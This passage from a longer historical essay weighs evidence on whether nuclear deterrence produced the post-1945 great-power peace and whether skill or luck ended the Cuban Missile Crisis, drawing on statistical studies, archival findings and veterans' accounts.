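Because the records are so incomplete, each side's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. Tertrais expects anyone who says the world came close to nuclear war to show how the incident would have led to the use of nuclear weapons. Pelopidas and Sagan distrust claims of control unless someone can show that the controls worked. Each side can therefore treat a poorly documented incident as support for its own view.

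Neither starting point seems right for a historian, because "luck prevented a war that day" and "the safeguards prevented a war that day" are both claims about what would have happened otherwise, and both need evidence. If the files do not show who knew what or why they held back, the cause of the escape is unknown. It may stay unknown for many of the 49 episodes on Tertrais's list.

A government deciding whether to keep missiles on high alert is in a different position, because it exposes other people to the danger. It seems fair to ask it to show that its controls work, as regulators ask of an airline or a nuclear plant. Lewis and colleagues make the comparison with airlines, which analyse accidents openly and in detail to restore public confidence. Nuclear-armed governments keep their risk assessments secret, so outsiders checking Tertrais's favourable judgement have to rely largely on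 what those governments choose to release.

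## Whether nuclear weapons prevented war among the great powers

When Gaddis wrote his essay on the long peace in 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union had gone about forty years without fighting each other. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, recounts his astonishment, since some of the two countries' quarrels would probably have led to all-out war in an earlier period. Gaddis offered several reasons for the peace, including the simple structure of a world with two dominant powers and the spy satellites that let each watch the other. He also gave nuclear weapons much of the credit, because they made leaders more careful in a crisis.

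Two years later, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that the bomb had made little difference. Anyone who thinks it prevented a third world war has to assume that there would have been one without it, he wrote, and he saw no good reason to assume that.

### The case that conventional war was frightening enough

The Second World War killed some 50 million people and destroyed the three regimes that brought it about. Mueller thinks few people who remembered it could regard a repeat with anything but horror. The First World War was horrible too and did not prevent the Second, but he argues that most countries did learn the lesson, and that war came again because a few others wanted territory. After 1945 only the two big winners could have started another world war, and both were fairly content with what they had. Soviet ideology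 favoured revolution and subversion over Hitler's kind of conquest.

Even a Soviet leader who wanted to take Western Europe would have had to consider American industrial capacity. During the Second World War, American industrial output grew by 15% a year, and the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots. Mueller argues that if Soviet troops had overrun Western Europe, Moscow would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains but no way to stop the United States from mobilising for a long war. The comparison also weakens his argument, because Japan attacked despite American industrial strength.

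Mueller's stronger example is the Korean War. The bomb did not prevent the North Korean invasion of 1950, in which Stalin at least acquiesced even though the United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons. The American response showed how easily a limited attack could grow into a large war. "There have been no Koreas since Korea," Mueller wrote in 1988, and he thought the lesson would have been the same without nuclear weapons.

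Mueller compares nuclear war to a jump from the 50th floor and another world war to a jump from the 5th. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both. The comparison is weak because governments have often started wars without expecting disaster. In 1914 many leaders expected a short war, and Germany and Japan later had a run of quick successes. Mueller accepts this but thinks that after 1945 everyone expected escalation. That was probably true of Stalin and Truman. It is less certain for later leaders with new tanks and aircraft and a plan that promised a quick victory. Nuclear weapons make such a plan much harder to believe in.

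Mueller also concedes that nuclear weapons would probably make a major war less likely if someone like Hitler took over a great power, or if an unprecedented crisis broke out in central Europe. He describes this effect as extra insurance against an unlikely calamity. He and Gaddis therefore disagree largely about how unlikely the calamity was. If the chance of such a leader or crisis was 10% over forty years, the insurance was valuable even though the world would probably not have needed it.

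The rival causes predict different things, and each has trouble with at least one fact.

| Proposed cause of the long peace | What it predicts | A fact that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | Nuclear-armed rivals avoid major war even when they are deeply dissatisfied | The superpowers also avoided war before 1949, when only one had the bomb |
| Memory of the world wars | The peace weakens as the wartime generation dies | The peace has outlasted nearly all the leaders who fought |
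| Satisfaction with the status quo | A dissatisfied great power attacks its rivals | Russia invaded Ukraine but has not gone to war with NATO |
| Fear of a long conventional war | Industrial strength deters attack, with or without the bomb | Japan attacked the United States in 1941 |
| Division between two dominant powers | Great-power war becomes more likely after 1991 | No great-power war has followed |

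The Cold War is a poor test because all five causes favoured peace for most of it. Mueller himself calls the stability of those years "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. If so, removing either the bomb or the memory of world war alone might have changed nothing.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

Political scientists have tried to isolate the effect of nuclear weapons by testing whether pairs of countries that both have them fight less often than other pairs. The studies compare thousands of pairs, with one observation per pair each year.

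*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, although such pairs take more risks in smaller disputes. It also found that disputes and war both become more likely when only one state has them. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) used different methods and found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war with each other. Bell and Miller point out that earlier work implied such pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to do so.

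An estimate that large is usually a sign of what statisticians call separation. The standard model estimates how much a factor multiplies the odds of war. If the data contain no war between two nuclear states, the multiplier that fits best is zero, and the estimate keeps shrinking toward zero until the calculation stops. Methods that limit extreme estimates for rare events produce a more moderate figure with a wide margin of error. Researchers can therefore reach very different results from much the same history.

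The other source of disagreement is the Kargil war of 1999. The usual threshold for a war is 1,000 battle deaths, and *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) cites a count that puts Kargil just over it. Estimates of the Pakistani dead vary widely, and a slightly lower count would exclude Kargil. Nuclear states would then appear never to have fought a war with each other, and statistical models would estimate an enormous effect of nuclear weapons because of separation, which occurs when a variable perfectly predicts an outcome. Including Kargil removes this apparent certainty.

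By a rough calculation, adding a single war turns nuclear pairs from the most peaceful group into one that looks unusually warlike. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, with a total of 1,115 pair-years. One war in that time is a rate of about 0.09% a year. At that rate, pairs without nuclear weapons would have fought about 460 wars over their 513,622 pair-years, far more than they did.

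That comparison is biased against finding a deterrent effect, because most of the other pairs have no reason to fight and often no means. Bailo and Goldsmith give Tanzania and Turkey as an example. A better test compares the record with the rate at which the nuclear pairs would have fought without the bomb. If that rate was one war per 1,000 pair-years, the expected number is about one, which matches the record. If it was one per 200, the expected number is five or six, and the chance of seeing no more than one was about 2.5%. The record is therefore consistent with either a strong effect or none, because nobody can observe that rate.

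Later work has not settled the matter. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's study, argues against pooling so many dissimilar pairs of states. It reports a robust deterrent effect after accounting for differences between the pairs.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to make a fairer comparison by building an artificial twin for each of three nuclear pairs. They combined other pairs of states with similar histories of conflict so that each twin matched the real pair as closely as possible before both states had the bomb, then compared the two after that point. India and Pakistan had more conflict than their twin after 1990, but China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States. The twins are only approximations, since wars and clashes are rare and hard to predict, but the mixed result is a reason to doubt that the bomb affects all rivals in the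 same way.

This research builds on the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that two states which cannot win a nuclear war may feel safer fighting a small conventional one. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) argues that conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If this is right, some of the peace came from the same instability that made the nuclear age dangerous. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes the mixed findings to a failure to count indirect conflicts. That is a serious omission for the Cold War, when the superpowers armed opposing sides in many countries while avoiding each other's troops.

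### Whether the peace is a real change

A long period without a world war may need no special explanation. The great powers of Europe avoided war with each other for 43 years without nuclear weapons, from 1871 to 1914, and then fought the First World War. The peace since 1945 was slightly shorter than this earlier peace when Gaddis published his essay, but is now almost twice as long.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the process that generates wars changed after 1945, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He first published the results in 2018 and restated them in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019). Most of the wars were small, and a few were vastly larger than the rest. If Americans' heights followed this kind of pattern, with the same average as today, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as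 tall as the Empire State Building. Long runs of small wars are normal in such data, so such a run is weak evidence that the underlying process has changed.

| Period | Large wars (at least 26,625 battle deaths) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 alone | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated many histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, keeping the dates of the real wars and drawing their sizes at random from the whole record. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars. He estimates that the present pattern would have to last about another 100 years before researchers could confidently call it a change. Even if there had been no large wars after 2003, they could do so only a few decades sooner. On the same assumptions, the chance of a war at least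 as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% in any century.

The table also makes the early twentieth century look like the exception. From 1823 to 1913 there were nine large wars, or about one every ten years, which is close to the rate after 1940.

However, Clauset's 62% is the chance of such a quiet stretch at any point in the record. That is a sensible test if people noticed the long peace only because it was quiet. But someone who believes in nuclear deterrence has a reason to pick out 1945 in advance, so the chance of a lull in those particular years matters more to them. At the rate before 1940, about ten large wars should have followed in the next 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer would have been about 5%. Using the average rate for the whole record, that chance would have been about 15%. These rough figures treat wars as independent, but they make the peace look more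 unusual than 62% does.

Spagat and colleagues make the strongest case that war did decline. They object that the standard data set, which Clauset used, includes nineteenth-century wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. They use a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including colonial and civil wars. From 1800 to 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. That rate would have produced about 82 wars between 1951 and 2011, but there were 49. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

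The evidence is weaker for larger wars. After 1950, 28 wars killed more than the median of 4,178 soldiers, compared with about 40 predicted by the earlier rate. For the largest wars, the results are ambiguous. Spagat and colleagues point out that their test would often miss a real decline among large wars because there are so few of them. Around the median size, it has less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% decline.

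*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also found that the most likely turning point was about 1950, even with the older data. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. A date near 1950 does not show whether Gaddis or Mueller is right, because the first Soviet bomb test and the start of the Korean War were less than a year apart, and either could have caused the change.

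The decline in war is clearest when small wars are counted. Most of those involved no nuclear state, so deterrence between nuclear powers can't explain much of the decline. Spagat and colleagues instead point to the lessons of the Korean War and, later, to peacekeeping and the end of decolonisation. Great-power wars are too rare for this kind of analysis. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general may not have.

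### Arms races that should have ended

Tannenwald's point that the superpowers kept competing for an advantage has since grown into a broader criticism of deterrence theory. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that the competition made sense. It is hard to build a force that can survive a first strike, and a rival with better sensors and more accurate missiles may later be able to find and destroy it. A government that stopped competing could therefore lose its ability to retaliate.

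Gavin adds that the United States worked hard to keep the bomb from its allies as well as its enemies, which would be a strange policy if nuclear weapons simply made everyone safer. In *Nuclear Reactions* (2021), Mark Bell argues that countries use the bomb to pursue very different aims, such as acting more aggressively or more independently of an ally. This fits his earlier finding with Miller that nuclear states get into more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear ones, apparently because they expand their interests after they acquire the bomb.

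Nuclear weapons have not made conventional forces redundant. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a conventional war that could turn nuclear by accident, with the risk depending partly on how long the war lasts. In this model, deterrence may require larger conventional forces.

This criticism weakens Waltz's claim that rough parity hardly mattered once both sides could retaliate. If leaders doubted that their weapons would survive an attack, some Cold War crises were more dangerous than he supposed, and fear of conventional war or plain caution may have played a larger part in preventing war. Nuclear weapons may still have deterred both sides, because two governments can compete intensely and still be too frightened to fight.

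### Ukraine in 2022 and South Asia in 2025

Mueller attributed peace partly to the great powers' satisfaction with the status quo. That condition no longer held in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and tried to conquer a large neighbour. NATO governments armed Ukraine, but Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops, saying it would mean a third world war. Russia did not attack the bases in Poland through which the weapons passed.

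Fear of NATO's conventional strength could explain Russia's restraint, but it is harder to explain NATO's restraint that way, because NATO had the stronger conventional forces. In 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, out of Kuwait. Ukraine is much bigger than Kuwait and Russia is much stronger than Iraq, so the cases are not closely matched, but nuclear weapons probably explain a large part of the difference in response. Fear of nuclear war helped prevent a war between Russia and NATO, but it also gave Russia more freedom to continue its war against Ukraine.

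The danger that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine was apparently serious in the autumn of 2022. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that American intelligence put the chance of a tactical nuclear strike at about 50%. Some other accounts give similar odds conditional on a collapse of the Russian army in southern Ukraine. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson that November with most of its troops there intact, so officials never found out whether they were right. The estimate also concerned a strike on Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so it does not measure the chance of war between nuclear powers.

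India and Pakistan provide a different test because they have fought repeatedly over Kashmir and neither is content with the status quo. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over the next three days the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles, and both hit air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May after American officials became heavily involved.

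*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale war between India and Pakistan since 1998. It also describes how India's response to terrorism intensified over crises in 2016, 2019 and 2025. The memory of the world wars and satisfaction with the status quo explain little here, so the limits on the fighting are better evidence for deterrence than anything in Cold War Europe. They are not conclusive, though, because India and Pakistan also fought no major war between 1971 and 1990, before Pakistan counted as a nuclear state. India's decisive victory in 1971 may explain that earlier peace.

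The trend since 2016 is worrying even if deterrence works. Each government may conclude from the last crisis that it can safely escalate a little further in the next, and neither knows where the limit is.

### Evidence that could decide the question

Gavin prefers documents to statistics as evidence. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, two political scientists whose statistical work he criticised, reply in Good Authority that he underrates what statistics can add. For great-power war, documents seem more promising, because a few dozen pairs of nuclear states will always be a small sample and waiting for another century of data would take too long.

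Historians can explain the same decision in opposite ways. During the Kargil war, India kept its troops from crossing the line that divides Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith quote one scholar who, citing India's army chief, attributes this mainly to concern for world opinion, and another who rejects that explanation and infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the reason. Pakistan's motives are just as disputed, and *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks, rejects Sagan's account of them.

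Minutes of private discussions would be more useful than later interviews, especially minutes from a crisis in which a government thought it could win a conventional war. They would support Gaddis if they showed that its leaders held back because of nuclear weapons, and Mueller if they showed that the leaders expected unacceptable losses even in victory.

Soviet files on the 1969 border fighting with China may be the best place to look for evidence of whether nuclear weapons prevented war. China had only a small nuclear force, and the Soviet Union was far better armed. But a Soviet invasion could have led to an endless land war, and Mueller cites the Russian historian Roy Medvedev on Soviet fears of fighting "a poorly armed but extremely populous and fanatical China". Full records of the Politburo's discussions that year could show whether its members feared China's few warheads more than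 its hundreds of millions of people.

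## Whether skill or luck ended the Cuban Missile Crisis

Kennedy secretly taped his meetings with his advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, and the 43 hours of surviving recordings give historians something close to full minutes. But the recordings cover only the White House, and a lot happened elsewhere. Dobbs estimated in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2008) that less than half of the American records were public and that most Soviet and Cuban records were closed to Western historians. Much of the evidence about ships, aircraft and missile crews comes from veterans who spoke decades later.

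### Thirteen days

Khrushchev began secretly shipping missiles to Cuba in the summer of 1962. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023), a review of the scholarship, identifies two main motives. Khrushchev wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion, after American-backed Cuban exiles had tried to invade at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He also wanted to narrow a large American lead in long-range weapons.

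| Date | Main events |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Kennedy learns that a U-2 spy plane has photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba |
| 22 October | He announces the discovery on television, along with a naval blockade that he calls a quarantine |
| 26 October | Khrushchev offers to withdraw the missiles if the United States promises not to invade Cuba |
| 27 October | Khrushchev adds a demand that American missiles leave Turkey. A Soviet crew shoots down a U-2 over Cuba, another U-2 strays over the Soviet Union, and American ships force the submarine B-59 to surface. That evening Kennedy secretly agrees to remove the missiles from Turkey |
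| 28 October | Khrushchev announces that he will withdraw the missiles from Cuba |

According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October and did not leave until 1 December. American intelligence never detected them.

### The case for skill

Kennedy's first instinct was to attack. On 16 October he told his advisers that they should be "preparing to take out these missiles". But he kept the discovery secret for six days, which gave him time to think, and within two days he had become the main advocate of a blockade. In *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an extract from his book published by Literary Hub, the historian Martin Sherwin gives some of the credit to serendipity. He describes a lunch on 16 October at which Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kennedy that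 an attack would bring reprisals in Turkey or Berlin. The lunch probably mattered less than Sherwin thinks, because Kennedy already suspected that the Soviet Union's motive for the missiles was Berlin and would very likely have heard the same warning from someone else.

The air force could not promise that an air strike would destroy more than 90 to 95% of the missiles. The Soviet Union had sent 36 medium-range missiles, so two to four might have survived, each with a one-megaton warhead. A strike would also have killed Soviet soldiers and left Khrushchev little room to back down. A blockade put pressure on him without killing anyone, and Kennedy could still order a strike later.

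The sociologist David Gibson studied tapes of the advisers' discussions that led to the blockade. In Morgan's summary, nobody could make a case that a blockade alone would force Khrushchev to remove missiles that were already in Cuba. The group reached agreement partly because they stopped discussing the possibility that, if the blockade failed, they might have to bomb missiles that were ready to fire.

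Kennedy's restraint on 27 October is better evidence of skill. He had said earlier that if a U-2 was shot down, the United States would attack the battery responsible. When a Soviet missile destroyed one over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, Kennedy held back because a strike would have escalated the crisis just as Khrushchev was offering a deal.

Khrushchev was more careful than he appears in the popular story. In the *Saturday Evening Post*, Alsop and Bartlett (1962) made famous a remark by Secretary of State Dean Rusk: "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." Readers pictured Soviet ships stopping at the last moment in front of American destroyers on 24 October. Dobbs found that no such confrontation took place. Khrushchev had turned his missile-carrying ships around more than 24 hours earlier, and they were over 500 miles from the American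 fleet when Kennedy thought an interception was imminent. Khrushchev had also forbidden his forces in Cuba to fire on U-2s.

Kennedy personally shaped much of the final bargain. Most of his advisers wanted to answer only Khrushchev's first letter and ignore the demand about Turkey, but Kennedy kept returning to the idea of a trade. The 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey were obsolete, and he thought Khrushchev would settle sooner if he could present their removal as a win. On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would be gone within four to five months, and he swore the few advisers who knew to secrecy.

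For years, the secrecy shaped how people understood the crisis. After Kennedy gave Bartlett a long off-the-record interview, Alsop and Bartlett portrayed Stevenson as the man who had wanted to trade away missiles. Robert Kennedy's memoir disclosed the essence of the assurance in 1969, and several of the president's advisers confirmed it in *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a joint statement in Time for the twentieth anniversary. Schelling's idea of brinkmanship may help explain why both leaders grew so anxious to settle, but Kennedy also made a concession to reach a settlement.

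Kennedy and Khrushchev had both helped cause the crisis they were trying to end. Kennedy had approved the Bay of Pigs landing and then a covert campaign against Castro, which gave Khrushchev good reason to expect an invasion of Cuba. Khrushchev's plan to hide missiles there was badly thought out. Radchenko and Zubok, in *Blundering on the brink*, use newly released Soviet documents to show that a commander who knew little about missiles assured him that Cuba's palm trees would conceal them. Officers who surveyed the sites found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground, but this news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

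### Two spy planes

Khrushchev did not order the attack on Anderson's U-2. Soviet officers in Cuba expected an invasion at any moment, and the crew tracking the aircraft feared that its photographs would help the invaders. When the crew called headquarters, General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander, was out, so his deputy gave permission to fire. The defence minister later called the decision "too hasty" but punished nobody.

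Historians broadly accept this account, which rests on Soviet military sources, but differ slightly over motive. Dobbs also emphasizes the influence of Castro, who had ordered his own gunners to fire on American aircraft and urged the Soviet forces to do the same. In Washington, nobody could explain why Moscow would shoot down an aircraft while offering a deal. Kennedy did not know that Khrushchev had forbidden the attack when he had to decide whether to retaliate.

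The second U-2 was on a routine flight unrelated to Cuba. Captain Charles Maultsby had taken off from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole, which were used to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights blinded him, he lost his way, and he spent about 90 minutes over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters went up after him, and American F-102 fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect him. In Dobbs's reconstruction, air force commanders took an hour and a half to tell McNamara that Maultsby was in Soviet airspace, and neither McNamara nor Kennedy learned about the fighters until the incident was over.

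The flight undoubtedly took place. Kennedy complained at the time that "there's always some son of a bitch that doesn't get the word", and Khrushchev wrote to him that such an intrusion could push the Soviet Union to "a fateful step". The details of the chase are less certain. Katzenstein writes that the Soviet pilots held their fire at the last moment as the U-2 corrected its course, but Dobbs says they were trying to shoot it down. The US Air Force gave Dobbs no records of the flight despite three years of requests, and its official history of Maultsby's unit calls the mission "100 percent successful".

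### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had reached the waters around Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The American crews hunting them did not know about the torpedoes. To signal the submarines to surface, the crews dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades. McNamara had ordered a signalling procedure so that Soviet captains would not mistake the charges for an attack. Washington sent the instructions to Moscow, but there is no evidence that they reached the submarines.

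The Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October with flat batteries and foul air, after temperatures inside had passed 120 degrees Fahrenheit. Captain Valentin Savitsky climbed the conning tower and was lit up by searchlights, while an American aircraft fired warning shots on either side of the bow. In the usual telling, he thought the war had started and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, talked him out of it. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, who told reporters in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

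American deck logs confirm the pursuit. The National Security Archive (2022), which published the only public account Arkhipov ever gave, makes clear that the evidence about the torpedo is weaker.

- Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept team, made the story public through a Russian journalist in 1995. He said that Savitsky ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo.
- Arkhipov spoke at a Moscow conference in 1997 and was angry about Orlov's story. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived and then used his weapons, and he did not mention his own part.
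- Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow way down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

Two other officers from B-59 support the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but they were repeating what they had heard. Arkhipov is the only one of these witnesses who was on the tower, and he wanted to protect the navy's reputation. Savitsky died before the 1997 conference. The order apparently never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, and Morgan concludes that B-59 was not quite as close to firing as historians once thought.

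It seems likely that Savitsky panicked and Arkhipov calmed him. Arkhipov's judgement was skilful, but the blocked ladder was luck. It was also partly luck that Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on that submarine rather than one of the other three.

### Warheads that Washington did not know about

Besides the warheads for the long-range missiles, the Soviet Union had sent about 100 smaller ones for use against an invasion. Morgan counts 104 and Dobbs 98, possibly because Dobbs left out six warheads for coastal defence missiles. Americans learned of the smaller warheads only in 1992, when General Anatoli Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, revealed them at a conference in Havana. American intelligence had also underestimated the number of Soviet soldiers. McNamara told Kennedy there were 6,000 to 8,000, but there were about 43,000.

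This finding is one of the most firmly established about the crisis, because Soviet documents and several veterans support it. It was also partly foreseeable. On 26 October John McCone, the head of the CIA, showed Kennedy a photograph of a short-range Soviet rocket and said it could carry a nuclear warhead, but nobody pursued the matter.

Soviet troops had moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American base at Guantánamo Bay. Historians disagree about who had the authority to fire them. Katzenstein says the local commander controlled them for several days at the height of the crisis. Morgan says the commander, Pliyev, had authority at first, but Moscow then reserved it for itself. Even if Morgan is right, a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could have launched one, because the warheads had no locks.

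It is unclear whether Soviet officers in Cuba would have used their tactical nuclear weapons. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, wrote that these weapons were the only way to repel a massive assault, but he also said that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war." Morgan thinks nuclear use was likely, and cites the U-2 incident as a case where frightened officers had already ignored Moscow. The comparison is reasonable, but firing a nuclear weapon is a much bigger step than firing at a spy plane.

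Kennedy had made the danger worse with a public warning on 4 September that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive weapons in Cuba. He meant to deter Khrushchev, who instead sent more tactical warheads, including a dozen for short-range rockets. In Pelopidas's terms, nuclear war was avoided partly despite Kennedy's attempt at control.

These weapons mattered only if American forces attacked, and it is unclear whether they would have done so. Morgan writes that Kennedy intended to order air strikes and an invasion if there was no settlement, and that he told the military to be ready by 29 or 30 October. Dobbs notes that Kennedy was also preparing for a public trade of the missiles in Turkey. He may have been keeping both options open.

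### False alarms and a disputed launch order

In American military records, Sagan found several false alarms from the same week. On 25 October a guard at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, signalling that war had begun, and pilots had started down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them. On 28 October radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit the area around Tampa, Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite came over the horizon. The facility that normally warned the operators about satellites was busy watching for a Soviet missile test.

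These cases are well documented, but some came closer to disaster than others. The Wisconsin pilots could have taken off and found no enemy. A report of a missile about to land on Florida was more dangerous because it reached the national command post, though it was soon disproved when nothing exploded.

A much more alarming story has far weaker evidence. In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a claim by John Bordne, who had served with an American missile unit on Okinawa, that crews there received a coded order on 28 October to launch nuclear cruise missiles. Bordne said Captain William Bassett refused because the alert level was too low for a launch. Bassett had died by then. Other veterans of the unit told *Stars and Stripes*, the American military newspaper, that no such order came, and nobody appears to have produced a document recording one. Without better evidence,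 the story should carry little weight in judging the crisis.

### What the participants thought the odds were

Kennedy reportedly put the risk at between one in three and even. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022) describes this as a quiet remark to his brother during the crisis about the chance of nuclear war. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who studies nuclear risk, says Kennedy made the estimate after the crisis and was referring to the chance of war. Theodore Sorensen's biography of Kennedy, the usual source for the figure, also places the remark after the crisis. The estimate shows how frightened Kennedy was, and he did not know about the tactical warheads or the submarines' torpedoes.

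Allison adds that nothing historians have discovered since makes war look less likely than those odds, but two findings do. Khrushchev had turned his ships around before the supposed showdown at sea, and Kennedy was more willing to trade than almost anyone realised. The tactical warheads, however, do make an invasion look more dangerous than Kennedy knew.

McGeorge Bundy thought the risk of nuclear war during the crisis was fairly small, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*. He agreed that the risk was greater than at any time before or since, but he believed that Kennedy and Khrushchev were too aware of the consequences to let it happen. He said this before the 1992 conference in Havana, and his reason covers only decisions that the two leaders controlled.

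After hearing about the tactical warheads in 1992, McNamara gave a much higher figure, a 99% probability that an American invasion would have started a nuclear war. Unlike Kennedy's estimate, this figure assumes that the invasion takes place. It adds about 5 percentage points to the overall risk if the chance of an invasion was 5%, and about 40 points if the chance was 40%. Bundy and McNamara could therefore have agreed about what an invasion would lead to and still disagreed widely about the overall danger, depending on what they thought Kennedy would do if Khrushchev refused his offer.

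McNamara's explanation also changed. He and other advisers wrote in *Time* that the peaceful outcome was "fundamentally the achievement of two men", but warned that the gravest risk had come from events beyond their control. Later he said more bluntly, "It was luck that prevented nuclear war" (quoted in RealClearPublicAffairs' *Great American Stories*, 2022), adding that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro had all been rational.

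When Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, called the outcome "dumb luck", he probably meant that he doubted the president's policy, whereas McNamara thought that even good policy might not have been enough. Acheson had argued strongly for an immediate air strike. The Spectator (1962) reported that December that he had admitted Kennedy was right and he was wrong, but his later verdict returned to his first opinion.

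### Uncertainty without odds

Katzenstein thinks all these estimates overlook the difference between risk, where people can put odds on the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot, sometimes because they do not know what the outcomes are. Nobody in the White House could have put odds on a pilot losing his way in the northern lights while a submarine captain nearly 5,000 miles away mistook a signal for an attack. In Katzenstein's account, the leaders stopped weighing how probable a nuclear war was and became afraid that it was possible at all. Each then came to see accidental escalation as a more pressing threat than the other leader.

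He uses this to criticise explanations that rely on calculation. The United States had about 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, which should have deterred Khrushchev from sending the missiles and made Kennedy bolder about removing them, but it did neither. If stress had made the leaders irrational, they should have lashed out, but they did not.

The argument works against theorists who count warheads, but less well against Waltz, who thought that numbers hardly mattered once a country could expect a few weapons to get through. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* estimates that the Soviet Union could have launched about 250 weapons in a first exchange, against 3,000 American ones. Waltz would have expected Kennedy's caution, though Khrushchev's gamble is harder for him to explain.

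Katzenstein is right that a figure such as "one in three" suggests a precision nobody had. But a president still has to compare a blockade with an air strike, and can judge one more dangerous without knowing the odds of either. Rejecting odds altogether would also rule out saying that war was more likely during the crisis than in an ordinary week of 1962, which Katzenstein plainly believes.

### Whether the two readings conflict

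Recent historians mostly put less weight on skill than the first accounts did. Sherwin calls the crisis "history's luckiest nonevent", and Radchenko and Zubok think the difference between peace and catastrophe often comes down to "pure chance". According to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Serhii Plokhy used Ukrainian archives to follow the Soviet units in Cuba and stresses how badly each government misread the other. Allison puts more weight on what the leaders did, especially their private messages and their restraint. But he also accepts Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war, so he can hardly think skill made the outcome safe.

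Skill and luck largely explain different things. Skill explains why neither leader ordered an attack and how they found terms both could accept. It does not explain why Savitsky did not fire his torpedo, or why the American and Soviet fighters did not meet over the Bering Strait. The leaders' caution also did not stop a missile crew in eastern Cuba from shooting down an American U-2.

Fear of such events also helped to end the crisis, because losing some control made Khrushchev more determined to settle before he lost more. He had first offered terms on 26 October. Early the next day Castro dictated a message urging him to launch a full nuclear strike if the Americans invaded, and later that day Soviet officers shot down the U-2 against Khrushchev's orders. Khrushchev later wrote to his ambassador in Havana that the telegram about Castro's message had helped force him to accept Kennedy's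 conditions.

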